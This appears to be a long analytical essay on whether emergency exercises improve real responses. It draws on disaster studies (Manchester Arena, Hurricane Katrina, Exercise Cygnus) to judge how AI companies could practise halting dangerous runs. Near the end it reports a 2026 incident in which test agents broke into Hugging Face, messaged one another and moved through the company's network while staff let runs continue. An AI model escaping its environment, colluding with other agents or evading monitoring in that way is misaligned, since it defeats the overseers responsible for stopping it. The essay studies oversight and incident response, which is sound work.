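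The effect of time pressure can depend on when people receive a computer's advice. Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage. When the advice came first, the shorter time reduced accuracy about as much as it did for people working alone. When people inspected the image before seeing the advice, the advice protected them from the effect of the shorter time. In most cases, though, the person and computer together did worse than the computer would have done alone.

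In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had people solve logic puzzles with AI help. Time pressure changed which kinds of help were most useful, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used its help differently from those who didn't. A company therefore can't assume that a monitoring screen that works well in a relaxed trial will work equally well under time pressure.

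The study whose participants are most like trained overseers is *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), by Emely Rosbach and colleagues. They had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon an estimate that had been right. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, though it appeared to make the experts rely more heavily on bad advice when they followed it.

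None of these experiments involved stopping a dangerous system, and a pathologist expects the AI to be helpful, whereas the engineer is watching for AI that may be misbehaving. After four false alarms, the engineer may trust the monitor too little. The bias is more likely to appear if they ask an AI assistant about the fifth alert and it replies that the traffic is probably a logging error, because that answer is plausible and lets them go back to bed. Rieger and Manzey's result suggests an easy precaution, having the engineer record their own judgement before they see the assistant's.

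### Following a procedure and judging what is happening

The studies of pilots support a distinction between carrying out a practised procedure and judging an unfamiliar, ambiguous event. The 747 pilots could carry out practised procedures almost perfectly, but had trouble recognising that a procedure applied.

*Coping with Uncertainty* identifies three kinds of uncertainty in 102 people's reports of their own difficult decisions: not understanding the situation well enough, lacking information, and having options that seem about equally good or bad. The engineer could easily face all three, since they don't know why the agents are sending the traffic or who owns the server, and both stopping and continuing look bad. Analysts face some of the same difficulty in ordinary security work. Higgins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *EduSOC*, point out that analysts often have incomplete or conflicting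 information, and that an alert's severity rating may not match the real threat.

The AI incidents that companies have publicly described have mostly required people to make a judgement before following a procedure. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. According to the company, some expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but it went ahead because the formal tests and user trials looked good. Once OpenAI had decided that the model was a problem, restoring the previous version took about a day.

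In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be a cyber-espionage campaign using its model, Claude. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic spent about ten days working out how far the campaign extended, and banned accounts as it found them. Identifying which accounts belonged to the same operation was harder than banning them, which is routine.

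Two companies' accounts of their own conduct are a small sample, and a fast-moving escape by AI agents could leave much less time for investigation. But both incidents began with weak or scattered signs, and a tabletop exercise makes such signs much easier to notice by gathering them into a scenario. Participants' statements about what they would do after noticing a problem are more believable, provided that someone has practised those steps. For example, a regulator has good reason to believe a team that says it can restore an old model within a day if it did so last month. But the exercise barely tests a team's claim that it would notice within a day that the new model was dangerous.

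Staff can also practise noticing incidents. In EduSOC, a classroom simulation, student teams spend about 90 minutes sorting a stream of real and false security alerts. AI characters from five invented departments supply information but don't reveal the answer. Among 50 students who completed surveys before and after, confidence rose, but gains in knowledge varied between classes. Higgins and colleagues didn't test the students under stress or in a real incident. An AI company running a similar exercise would need to count how many real incidents its staff caught, because their confidence might improve even if their judgement didn't.

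Agreed triggers could also replace some of the judgement with procedure, but only if a tired person can tell when a trigger has been met. A rule such as "Pause the run if the agents appear to be escaping" still requires the engineer to judge whether they are, whereas a rule based on how many monitors have flagged the run requires only a count.

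## Do people who took part in drills respond better to real emergencies?

Some of the health staff who responded to the suicide bombing at a Manchester concert in May 2017 had rehearsed a similar attack two months earlier. They later rated their training more highly than other responders did, but they didn't rate their own performance any higher. This is probably the most direct evidence on whether exercises improve a real response, and it comes mostly from one attack. Nearly all the other studies measure people during the exercise or soon afterwards, rather than in a real emergency.

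### Why this is hard to study

Researchers can't control when disasters happen, so they can't train one hospital, leave another untrained and send both the same casualties. They have to wait for an emergency in a place that has recently held an exercise, and by then it's too late to set up a fair comparison. Emergencies also differ, so if fewer patients die in the second of two attacks, the hospital may have improved or the injuries may have been less severe.

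People who attend exercises may also differ from those who don't. Suppose an AI company invites its 40 on-call engineers to practise halting a run, and 20 turn up. If those 20 later handle alerts better, the practice may have helped, or the keener engineers may have been the ones who came. The company could avoid this problem by drawing lots for places, but it would still need more real incidents than any company should want. If practice raised the chance of stopping a dangerous run from 50% to 70%, a researcher would need about 190 incidents, half of them handled by engineers who had practised, to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

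Researchers therefore tend to measure things that are easier to observe. In 1959 Donald Kirkpatrick published a way of evaluating workplace training that became a model with four levels of outcome: reaction, learning, behaviour and results. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) uses these levels to sort 13 studies of exercises about treating and transporting casualties before they reach hospital. It adds a level, "applied learning", for how well people perform during the exercise itself.

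| Outcome | What it could mean for the on-call engineer | Studies that measured it, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Finds the exercise useful | 10 |
| Learning | Knows who may halt another team's run | 10 |
| Applied learning | Halts a dummy run correctly in the exercise | 8 |
| Behaviour | Halts a real run when the alert calls for it | 2 |
| Results | The agents don't escape | 3 |

Success on one step doesn't guarantee success on the next. For example, the Dutch students presumably knew how to tick a box on a form, but they still wrote the dishonest recruitment message.

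The ladder also classifies outcomes by their subject, regardless of how well they were measured. If an engineer writes in a survey that a drill changed what they did last night, that counts as evidence about behaviour even though it is the engineer's own opinion. Much of the Manchester evidence is self-reported in this way.

### Two exercises and a bombing

In March 2017, Greater Manchester's health services were testing a new way to distribute casualties. Each hospital would know in advance how many patients it had to take, and of what kind, so ambulance controllers wouldn't have to phone hospitals to ask for beds.

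Exercise Elsa, the tabletop test of the plan, took place on 22 March. Its fictional casualties included children and people with burns. Exercise Socrates, the real-time test, followed a week later and simulated a suicide bombing and firearms attack at Manchester airport. It used the Emergo Train System, in which magnetic symbols on whiteboards represent patients and staff. Ratwatte and Skryabina, who reviewed research on the system, class it as a low-fidelity simulation.

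The real attack came at 22:31 on 22 May, when a suicide bomber detonated a homemade device in the foyer of the Manchester Arena as a crowd of 14,000 was leaving. Many in the crowd were teenagers, or children with their parents. The bomb killed 22 people, and another 116 needed hospital treatment.

To study the effect of exercises, Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff between August and December 2017 who had responded to the Manchester bombing or to either of two attacks in London that year. They received 86 replies, 79 of them from Manchester. Of the respondents, 36 had attended a recent exercise (three of these in London) and 50 had not. The two groups didn't differ significantly in jobs, experience or backgrounds. The researchers also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders, 13 of whom had attended Elsa, Socrates or both.

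The table gives some of the survey's comparisons. The first four rows are average ratings, where higher is better.

| | Attended an exercise | Did not attend |
|---|---|---|
| How well their own training had prepared them | 3.61 | 3.06 |
| How effective their own response was | 4.06 | 3.94 |
| Their organisation's command and coordination | 4.33 | 4.30 |
| Their organisation's internal communication | 3.86 | 4.00 |
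| Were clear about their main role | 92% | 90% |
| Followed the major incident plan | 79% | 79% |
| Understood how weaknesses in the plan would be fixed | 89% | 62% |

Skryabina and colleagues compared the groups on 18 main measures of training, equipment, roles and performance. Only the rating of personal training differed significantly. With 18 comparisons, one may well look significant by luck, but a difference this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand times, so it's probably real. It's also not very surprising, because people who have just had some training are likely to rate their training higher.

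The survey's nearest measure of conduct was whether people had followed the plan, and the two groups gave identical answers.

### What the staff remembered

The interviews were much more favourable to the exercises. One responder arrived at the hospital that night, saw people from Socrates and felt they had "done this" before. Another panicked for a couple of minutes, then found an action card (a short list of duties for that role) and "just fell into training mode". This responder set up the control room and switched on the computers and phones.

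Some interviewees described specific changes. One clinician had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space free for patients with head injuries, and said this had changed who went to theatre first. Staff at one hospital said the exercise had led them to move patients through in one direction and to treat injured parents alongside their children. Another interviewee said staff had fixed a few simple problems after the exercises, and so could concentrate on getting blood to patients.

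The most important claim comes from one interviewee, who said that managers decided to use the unfinished distribution plan on the night of the bombing only because the Socrates exercise had convinced them that it worked. If so, the exercise affected where every ambulance went, including those whose crews had never heard of the exercise.

Of the survey respondents who had attended Socrates, the real-time exercise, 24 of 28 said it had made a difference to their ability to respond, compared with 5 of 13 for Elsa, the tabletop. This is some reason to prefer exercises in which people carry out their tasks. But Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most of the respondents did hands-on work, so a discussion of regional coordination may have had less to offer them. Of the eight people who had attended both, five credited Socrates and three credited Elsa, but that is too few people to support a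 conclusion.

### How objective is the evidence?

Skryabina and colleagues conclude that their study provides "strong objective evidence" that the training and service development that came out of the exercises improved the response. They also say the exercises were effective at all four levels of Kirkpatrick's ladder.

The word "objective" is hard to justify, because all the researchers' evidence on performance came from asking staff what they thought of it, between about three and seven months after the attack. The researchers didn't compare how long patients waited for a scan or an operation, or ask independent assessors to judge decisions without knowing who had been trained. Some interviewees said the changes had saved lives, but nobody compared death rates. Others can check that managers decided to use the new plan. The claim that they would have decided differently without Socrates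 is one interviewee's judgement, though a credible one.

Replying was also voluntary, and staff who had found the exercises valuable may have been more likely to reply. Skryabina and colleagues acknowledge this and their reliance on self-reports. Three of them worked for Public Health England's Emergency Response Department when the exercises took place. They weren't on the teams that ran the exercises, but a study by people with no connection to the agency would be more reassuring.

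But the survey could have missed a large benefit, because it compared people who had mostly worked in the same health system on the same night. If Socrates produced a better plan, everyone worked under it. Some staff who had attended also said that their presence had helped colleagues who hadn't. The two groups could therefore look the same even if the exercise saved lives. A better comparison would be with a similar city that had held no exercise, but only seven people replied about the London attacks.

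Self-ratings can also hide a benefit. Of the people who had attended an exercise, 86% reported that the response had exposed weaknesses in the plan, compared with 64% of those who had not. Those who had attended may have known more about what should have happened and rated themselves more strictly.

The public inquiry into the attack judged the response far more harshly than the hospital staff did. Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* quotes its finding that the emergency services' overall performance was "far below the standard it should have been". The ambulance service sent too few paramedics into the foyer and didn't use the stretchers it had, although a police exercise a year earlier had revealed long delays in treating casualties, according to BBC News' *Manchester Arena attack*. Both accounts may be right, because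 about three quarters of the survey respondents worked for hospital trusts and only five for an ambulance service, and the hospitals may have done well with the patients who reached them. But a survey of hospital staff alone would have missed the worst failures in the overall response.

An AI company could make the same mistake. After an incident, the security team might truthfully report that a recent exercise helped it contain the escaped agents, without anyone asking why the night shift took six hours to raise the alarm.

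### Getting better at exercises

Hospitals that hold more exercises seem to get better at them. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, scored hospitals on their response to an invented hazardous materials emergency. Hospitals that had held at least three exercises in the past three years scored significantly higher than the rest. Scores were not significantly related to hospital size, teaching status, or participants' training and years of experience.

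These scores are better evidence than asking people whether they felt prepared, but the hospitals earned them in a statewide tabletop. Hospitals that had exercised more often may have been better prepared for a chemical spill, or just more used to reading a scenario and giving the answers evaluators want. The hospitals also weren't assigned to hold more or fewer exercises, so a well-run hospital might hold more exercises and score well for other reasons.

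*Impact of emergency preparedness exercise on performance* suggests only that frequent exercises "may result in improved overall response". Summaries can easily lose this caution. A Columbia University web page summarising the work of Agboola and colleagues has "Yes" under "Effective Intervention" and includes the claim that repeated exercises help improve "real-time response capabilities". A regulator who read only that page might think that someone had observed a response to a real emergency.

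*Hospital incident command system (HICS) performance in Iran; decision making during disasters* (Djalali, Castren and colleagues, 2012) describes tabletop exercises at 23 Iranian hospitals, usually about an earthquake. Three evaluators compared the participants' written decisions with standard checklists for each role. The average score was 85 out of a possible 192, and no hospital reached the "high" band. None of the hospitals had a disaster plan. Scores like these would be valuable if somebody later compared them with the hospitals' performance in a real emergency.

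If an earthquake then struck several of these cities, researchers could properly test predictive validity by checking whether the higher-scoring hospitals coped better. Djalali and colleagues say that the link between simulated performance and real outcomes "remains to be studied". Even without that test, an evaluator can recommend that a hospital without a disaster plan write one.

Researchers have also started to look at why some teams do better than others within an exercise. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 teams, mostly students, in five exercises of about 90 minutes each. The teams played a security unit dealing with several incidents at once. The organisers called these tabletop exercises, but participants also used simulated tools, for instance to block an internet address, and answered emails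 from invented colleagues and officials. The software recorded all of this.

The researchers graded each task by the kind of thinking it required, from recalling a fact to judging evidence or creating something new, and graded the teams' emails in the same way. A team that had to judge whether to inform the national cyber agency, but only replied "Thanks for the info", would show a large mismatch. Each step of mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 2, reduced the odds of completing a task by about a third. But the grades and mismatches together explained only about 4% of the variation in success. The measure was also rough, because the researchers gave the maximum mismatch to any task without an email, including many simple tasks that didn't need one.

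A statistical model did considerably better by combining the wording of the emails and activity logs with simple counts and timings, such as how many actions a team took and how quickly it answered emails. Given one completed task and one uncompleted task, it ranked them correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The wording alone gave about 73%, as did the counts and timings alone, while counting the grades of thinking gave 54%. The model used what teams did and wrote during the exercise, so it's closer to spotting a team in difficulty than to forecasting how that team would do next month.

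This gives AI companies a reason to keep records of the messages and actions from an exercise as well as the discussion notes. But Borchers and colleagues measured success only within the exercise, and their participants, unlike the engineer at ten to three, already knew that a crisis was under way.

### How many studies have measured a real response?

Of the 13 studies in Prashanth and colleagues' review, only the Manchester study followed people into a real mass-casualty incident. The other study that measured behaviour found that doctors from a Swedish course later took on jobs such as coordinating their department's preparedness, but it didn't measure how they responded to an emergency. Prashanth and colleagues call the Manchester study a "single uncontrolled observation" that can't establish cause and effect.

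Wider searches found little more evidence. A 2017 review led by Skryabina, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?*, covered 86 studies. Exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence, and helped organisations find gaps in their plans. Only a few studies reported long-term effects on people's work or on a real response. In the Manchester paper, Skryabina and colleagues call earlier attempts to link exercises to real incidents rather descriptive and lacking in rigour.

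Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still call the effect of exercises on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". They searched for advice on how to run exercises well and found 15 relevant studies. Ten of these each described a single exercise, and much of the advice in them came from organisers' own reflections or participants' feedback.

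Studies of training for incidents involving children are more encouraging about how long people remember what they learn. *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents* (Baxter, Ahmed and Lee, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found improvements in knowledge, skills and confidence, some lasting up to six months. In one study, emergency staff held weekly "disaster huddles" averaging seven minutes. Over 26 weeks, they carried out more of the critical actions correctly but didn't get significantly faster.

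But 15 of the 17 studies had a high or very high risk of bias. Many had no control group or relied on participants to assess themselves, and in some, many participants dropped out. In one study, doctors' average score on a quiz about triage (deciding which patients to treat first) rose from 49% before training to 73% four months after it, but only 14 of the 42 doctors took the later quiz. Doctors who had forgotten more may have been less inclined to take it. None of the studies measured how staff handled a real mass-casualty incident.

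Reviewers in this field often sound more certain than their evidence allows. Baxter and colleagues conclude that preparedness training is effective but that the evidence can't support definitive recommendations. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*, write that there is "no doubt" exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response, and in the next sentence ask for more rigorous evaluation. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (2023) also calls for rigorous evaluation, to determine whether full-scale exercises are effective.

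Exercises may help in real emergencies despite the lack of evidence. Most of these researchers never had a disaster in which to test the training, and knowing the plan and one's colleagues probably makes some difference. But when a company or regulator cites "research showing that exercises work", most of that research shows only that people learn things and feel more confident.

### What an AI company could expect

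An AI company has good reason to expect some of the benefits that staff described in Manchester. After an exercise, an engineer would probably know who can halt another team's run, and might recognise the security person who answers the phone. The company may also find that a new procedure works and be more ready to use it. An action card for the night shift would cost almost nothing, and the responder who panicked in Manchester evidently found one useful.

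It's less clear how long these benefits would last. The same responder, whose incident came two months after the exercise, couldn't say whether the response would have gone as well after six. OpenAI's 2023 policy recommended at least one safety drill a year, but the company later dropped the idea. With yearly drills, an incident at a random time would come six months after the last drill on average, and staff who had joined since that drill would have had no practice. Short, frequent sessions like the disaster huddles look more promising, but nobody has tested them in a real AI incident either.

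The Manchester study is also less relevant because the engineer's situation differs from that of the hospital staff. By the time casualties began to arrive, the staff knew there was an emergency, and everyone around them wanted them to treat the injured. The engineer has to decide whether a fifth alert means anything, then do something that will annoy another team. The study is better evidence about how people find their roles and work together after the company has declared an incident.

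The 108 participants in Exercise Elsa spent a day in March describing how they would respond to a mass-casualty attack, and in May some of them responded to one. Skryabina and colleagues asked whether the exercise had helped, but they didn't compare what anyone had said in the exercise with what that person did in the real response.

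## Do the weaknesses an exercise exposes recur in the real event?

In May 2016 the emergency services in Greater Manchester staged a mock terrorist attack at a shopping centre, and the police officer in charge of the first stage of the response couldn't keep up. The same thing happened to the officer in that role a year later, when a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena. Exercises before Hurricane Katrina and COVID-19 also exposed weaknesses that nobody had fixed by the time the disasters came. It's hard to say how often this happens, because people mostly look for forgotten warnings after a disaster.

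### One officer with too many jobs

The officer in Manchester was the force duty officer, an inspector who takes initial command of a major incident. If armed terrorists seem to be moving through a place attacking people, this officer can declare Operation Plato, a response the emergency services have agreed in advance. The police plan required the officer to tell the other services that it had been declared. Commanders then had to mark out zones so rescuers knew where they could work safely.

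The mock attack, Exercise Winchester Accord, involved suicide bombers and gunmen. Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry into the bombing, found that the duty officer in the exercise became overwhelmed, particularly in the early stages. According to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022), Saunders called the exercise a "significant missed opportunity" to plan a robust response. A tabletop might well have missed the problem that this operations-based exercise exposed, because tabletop participants take turns speaking and the inspector would not have received many calls at once.

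To fix the weakness, the force had to get a senior officer to accept the finding, change the job or its staffing, and practise the new arrangement. *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate warned an assistant chief constable about the same risk in November 2016, six months before the bombing. The inspector said that the force needed to deal with it urgently. Saunders concluded that the force had "longstanding corporate knowledge" of the danger.

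But the force didn't change the job enough to remove the danger. By May 2017 it had three plans for Operation Plato, and officers in vital roles disagreed about which one to follow, so staff had no settled new arrangement to practise. Saunders later recommended that anyone reviewing the plan consult people who had worked as force duty officer, which suggests that earlier reviewers hadn't always done so.

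It's less clear why senior officers didn't fix the problem. The job was probably manageable on ordinary nights, and splitting it would have required extra staff. The force also held more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing, and each one could add to the list of things to fix.

Inspector Dale Sexton was the duty officer on the night of the bombing. Within 26 minutes of the explosion, he was struggling to manage several roles and was hard to reach by phone. He had declared Operation Plato after mistaken reports of gunshots, but hadn't told the other emergency services. In Volume 2 of the Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), Saunders wrote that checks by more senior officers could have quickly corrected serious omissions. Almost all the senior commanders who gave evidence said that such checks weren't their job.

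Only three paramedics went into the City Room, the foyer where the bomb had exploded. Firefighters, who had suitable stretchers, took no part in the rescue there. Saunders concluded that one of the 22 people who died would probably have survived if the response had been better. Many people's mistakes contributed to this, not only those of the overloaded inspector.

Sexton disputed the finding about him. He told the inquiry that he wasn't overwhelmed and had deliberately kept the declaration from the other services because he feared they wouldn't send key responders into the City Room. If he was right, the exercise didn't predict his silence. Saunders rejected this explanation and found that Sexton had overlooked the task because he had too much to do. People had difficulty reaching Sexton by phone, which supports the finding that he was overloaded but doesn't show why he didn't tell the other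 services.

Greater Manchester Police accepted the findings. Its chief constable, Stephen Watson, admitted in a November 2022 statement, "We did not act upon learning from previous exercises", and said that acting on it could have reduced the burden on the duty officer.

According to a list of improvements by Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, the emergency services had a dedicated phone line to the duty officer by June 2017, the month after the bombing. In November they tested their initial response in an unannounced exercise. A phone line doesn't reduce the number of jobs one person has to do, but this one could have been in place a year earlier.

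The exercises had also left out control-room staff, who mattered on the night because they send out crews and pass on information. In July 2016, Exercise Sherman simulated an attack in the City Room, according to The Independent. But Deka Chambers' *Preventing and Responding to Terrorism* (2022), a summary of the inquiry's findings by a group of barristers, lists a failure to involve control rooms in exercises. Without control-room staff, an exercise can't test whether firefighters will get the order to come.

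An AI company's exercise could show that its on-call engineer has too much to do at once. The company would then need a second engineer on call. That engineer would have nothing to do on most nights, so a manager looking for savings might well cut the post.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent eight days in workshops deciding how to respond to Hurricane Pam, an invented storm that flooded New Orleans. *Hurricane Pam* (2006), a chapter of a US Senate committee's report on Katrina, says that the organisers had only six weeks to prepare. Planners normally write a plan and then test it in an exercise, but this time they used the exercise to write the plan. The workshops were therefore closer to a tabletop than Winchester Accord was.

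Katrina struck on 29 August 2005. In January 2006, Madhu Beriwal, the head of the company that had run the exercise, gave evidence to the committee. *Preparing for a Catastrophe* (Beriwal, 2006) compared the projections for Pam with the figures then available for Katrina.

| | Projected for Pam | Reported for Katrina by January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 20 inches | 18 inches |
| People in public shelters before landfall | over 55,000 | about 60,000 |
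| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 homes |
| Debris in Louisiana | over 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| People who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths in Louisiana | over 60,000 | 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

Several of Pam's forecasts of physical damage were close, but the planners badly underestimated how many people would leave. Beriwal credits much of the higher turnout to accurate weather forecasts and news coverage, but argues that officials also acted with Pam's projected deaths in mind. New Orleans ordered its first mandatory evacuation. The exercise may therefore have helped make its own forecast wrong, as Grierson's 1905 wargame did.

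The evacuation can't explain the whole difference in deaths. Pam's scenario covered about 1.9 million people, and if 36% had left, about 1.2 million would have stayed. If 80% to 90% left before Katrina, between 190,000 and 380,000 stayed, which is between a sixth and a third as many. But the reported deaths were about one fifty-sixth of the projection, and would have been about a fifteenth even if everyone still missing had died. Pam was also a slower storm, which makes flooding worse, and the planners may have been too pessimistic.

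The clearest weakness left unfixed was transport. At a follow-up workshop in July 2005, participants said they were "less than 10% done" with transport planning when they took buses and people into account. They wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers in place 50 hours before landfall. The city's emergency preparedness chief told them that New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. No level of government arranged the buses after that. The contractor delivered a draft transport plan two days before Katrina arrived.

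Participants had also worked out a "lily-pad" method of rescue, in which boats and helicopters take people to the nearest high ground and other teams move them on to medical centres. During Katrina, rescuers saved thousands of people this way, but the onward transport was missing, and some of those rescued spent days on dry ground without food or water.

The Manchester force had a year to act, but in Louisiana the workshop on buses took place only a month before the storm. Money was one cause of the delay. FEMA committed more than $1.5 million to the project, yet postponed a session planned for September 2004 because it couldn't find $15,000 for travel. The Senate committee thought Louisiana should have considered paying such small sums itself. FEMA had already published a study in 2002 showing that about 100,000 people in the area had no transport.

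The Pam exercise largely left out evacuation before the storm. FEMA had found the original proposal too expensive, and officials cut evacuation because other studies and existing plans already covered it. Government Executive's *Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill* (2006) reports that Senator Susan Collins complained that the cuts also made the simulated storm milder and left out the levee breaches the states had wanted to rehearse. Katrina's floodwater broke through the levees rather than coming over the top as it had in Pam.

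Leaving a topic out of an exercise can make people think somebody else has dealt with it. One question in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-403* was whether the Hurricane Pam exercise had given FEMA the impression that Louisiana had evacuation under control. One FEMA official told the committee's staff that the state had felt it did.

### Exercise Cygnus and COVID-19

In October 2016, Public Health England ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day command-post exercise about an influenza pandemic. About 950 people took part, from ministers to local emergency planners. The exercise report concluded that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient" for the extreme demands of a severe pandemic. The *UK Resilience Lessons Digest* (2023), a review of exercises by the UK government's Emergency Planning College, counts 22 lessons from Cygnus.

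The UK government acted on some of the exercise's 22 lessons. It set up a board to improve readiness for pandemic influenza and drafted emergency legislation that it later used as a basis for the Coronavirus Act of March 2020. But it then moved staff to preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The UK's COVID-19 Inquiry heard that the government had completed work on eight of the lessons by June 2020.

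One of the exercise's lessons looks like an exact forecast. Hospitals planned to free beds in a pandemic by moving patients into social care, but local responders in the exercise doubted that the care system could support those patients. In March and April 2020, hospitals in England discharged about 25,000 people to care homes, many without a test for the virus. Thousands of care home residents died in the first wave.

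The match between Cygnus and 2020 is weaker than it looks. Responders in Cygnus worried about whether care homes would have enough capacity. In 2020, one of the main dangers was that patients or staff would bring in the virus, and people still dispute how much of the spread came from hospital discharges. Fully fixing the capacity problem might have provided more beds and carers without any testing of the people entering the homes.

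Cygnus also began seven weeks into the invented pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely. Participants could discuss how to cope with the sick and the dead, but they didn't have to make the hardest decisions of early 2020, which were whether to close the country down or trace every contact to stop the disease spreading. An AI exercise that begins with agents already loose on the internet likewise skips the engineer's decision about the suspicious traffic.

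### Are these pairs picked in hindsight?

All three pairs came to public attention because a disaster followed the exercise. Exercises also produce long lists of weaknesses. The Emergency Planning College collected 456 lessons from 16 UK post-exercise reports covering 2009 to 2021, an average of about 28 each. Winchester Accord produced 19. If each of those 19 weaknesses independently had a one in ten chance of appearing in any large emergency, the chance that at least one would appear would be about 86%. An inquiry with years to search would probably find it, and nobody would hold an inquiry into weaknesses that had no effect.

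The published record has the same bias. Two of the 16 reports reached the college's collection through evidence to public inquiries. One covered Winchester Accord, and the other, from the Grenfell Tower fire inquiry, covered a London exercise about heavy snow. If no disaster had followed, those reports might never have become public.

To find out whether exercises identify the weaknesses that will matter in a real incident, a researcher also needs to count the steps that didn't fail. Suppose an AI company's incident plan has 100 steps. An exercise flags 20 of them as weak, and the company repairs none. A real incident then tests all 100 steps, and four of the 20 flagged steps fail, along with 16 of the other 80. The failure rate is 20% in both groups, so the exercise was no better than choosing 20 steps at random. Investigators who look only at the failures may still think the exercise predicted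 four of them, and be shocked that the company ignored the warnings.

If ten of the flagged steps and ten of the others had failed, the failure rates would have been 50% and 12.5%, and the exercise would have been a useful guide. The researcher would also have to count repaired weaknesses separately, since a successful repair makes the warning look wrong. Whoever judges which steps failed shouldn't know which ones the exercise flagged, because it's easy to see a match when looking for one.

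Nobody seems to have published a count of how often the weaknesses found in exercises recur in real emergencies. The Emergency Planning College sorted its 456 lessons into six themes, the largest being the format and flow of information (27.2% of the lessons) and gaps in planning and preparedness (24.0%). Similar complaints therefore come up in exercises about floods, oil spills and animal disease, but the figures don't measure how often the same weakness appeared in a real emergency afterwards, and a theme as broad as information flow would fit almost any disaster. In 2013 Kevin Pollock reviewed reports on 32 major UK emergencies since 1986 and found the same failings returning, but his review also started from events in which things had gone wrong.

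The written record of an incident can also hide a recurrence. More than nine months after the Manchester bombing, the force's senior leaders still hadn't realised that Sexton, the duty officer, had kept the Plato declaration to himself. The chief constable at the time had told an earlier review that the force could show Sexton had shared it, because others had told him so. A researcher who relied on the force's early account would have recorded that Sexton had shared the declaration.

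The hindsight objection is weakest against Winchester Accord, because the inspectorate singled out the duty officer's overload as urgent before the bombing, so nobody had to pick it out of the 19 lessons afterwards. Pam's participants had also reported before Katrina that the transport plan was barely begun. The objection is stronger against Cygnus, because its general conclusion that the country wasn't ready would have fitted almost any severe pandemic.

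An AI company could collect better evidence than a police force can. Large terrorist attacks are rare, but the engineer's monitors raise several alerts a week. After each exercise, the company could rank the weaknesses by how much it expects them to matter, lock the list away, and compare it with what goes wrong over the next hundred alerts. Small incidents would at least test whether people can find the right phone number at night, but they won't test everything. An overloaded engineer may cope well until a large incident.

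### Plans that reassure

Organisations can also keep a plan with known weaknesses because it reassures people. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that some plans are "fantasy documents", written for disasters that organisations have little experience of and probably can't control, such as the aftermath of a nuclear war. By treating the disaster as though it resembled something familiar, organisations persuade the public, regulators and often themselves, without necessarily lying, that experts can manage it.

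One of Clarke's examples is the oil industry's plan for a large spill in Prince William Sound, Alaska. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground there in 1989, equipment due within about five hours under the plan took more than twice as long to arrive. The plan had helped make oil shipping look acceptable for years without anyone having to clean up a spill that large.

An exercise can make such a plan more convincing. A company could rehearse only the parts it already does well, then tell a regulator that it has tested its emergency plan. Lawson makes a similar complaint about AI companies' "day after" sessions.

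People who run exercises reply that this criticism is wrong about what planning is for. Beriwal quoted the emergency managers' maxim "Plans are useless; planning is priceless" and pointed out that responders used the unfinished Pam plan in many ways. A federal official guessed that they had used almost 75% of it to some degree. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, told the committee's staff that copies were "flying everywhere". In Manchester, too, Saunders accepted that the draft plan for sending casualties to hospitals, which the health exercises had tested, worked well.

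The reply is largely right about the draft plan, although Beriwal's company ran Pam and 75% is only a guess. The draft recorded how little of the transport planning was finished, which people trying to reassure would not write. Clarke's argument applies better to the existing evacuation plans, because officials treated them as a reason not to discuss evacuation in the exercise.

Still, people can consult a useful plan too late. On the night of 27 August 2005, staff at the federal coordination centre searched the Pam plan and found tasks for federal agencies that nobody had dealt with. The night manager emailed this to the director at 4:07 in the morning, about a day before Katrina made landfall. The plan had listed these tasks months earlier, but no agency had to show that it had done them.

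A regulator could ask an AI company which weaknesses its exercise exposed, who has to repair each one, and whether anyone has tested the repair. These questions are more useful than asking whether the company has held an exercise.

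## What did OpenAI's staff do in the 2026 Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but they let the tests continue or soon restarted them. On 27 June, on-call staff traced an alert to agents that were passing messages to one another and moving through the company's network, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. This episode closely resembles the invented case of the engineer and the suspicious traffic.

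Most of what is publicly known about these decisions comes from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026. Outside lawyers and the security firm CrowdStrike helped the company with its response, and it is still separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day. That report covers what the agents did, but not OpenAI's investigation process or the events of 19 July, so METR didn't check the company's account of its own staff.

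### What staff learned, and when

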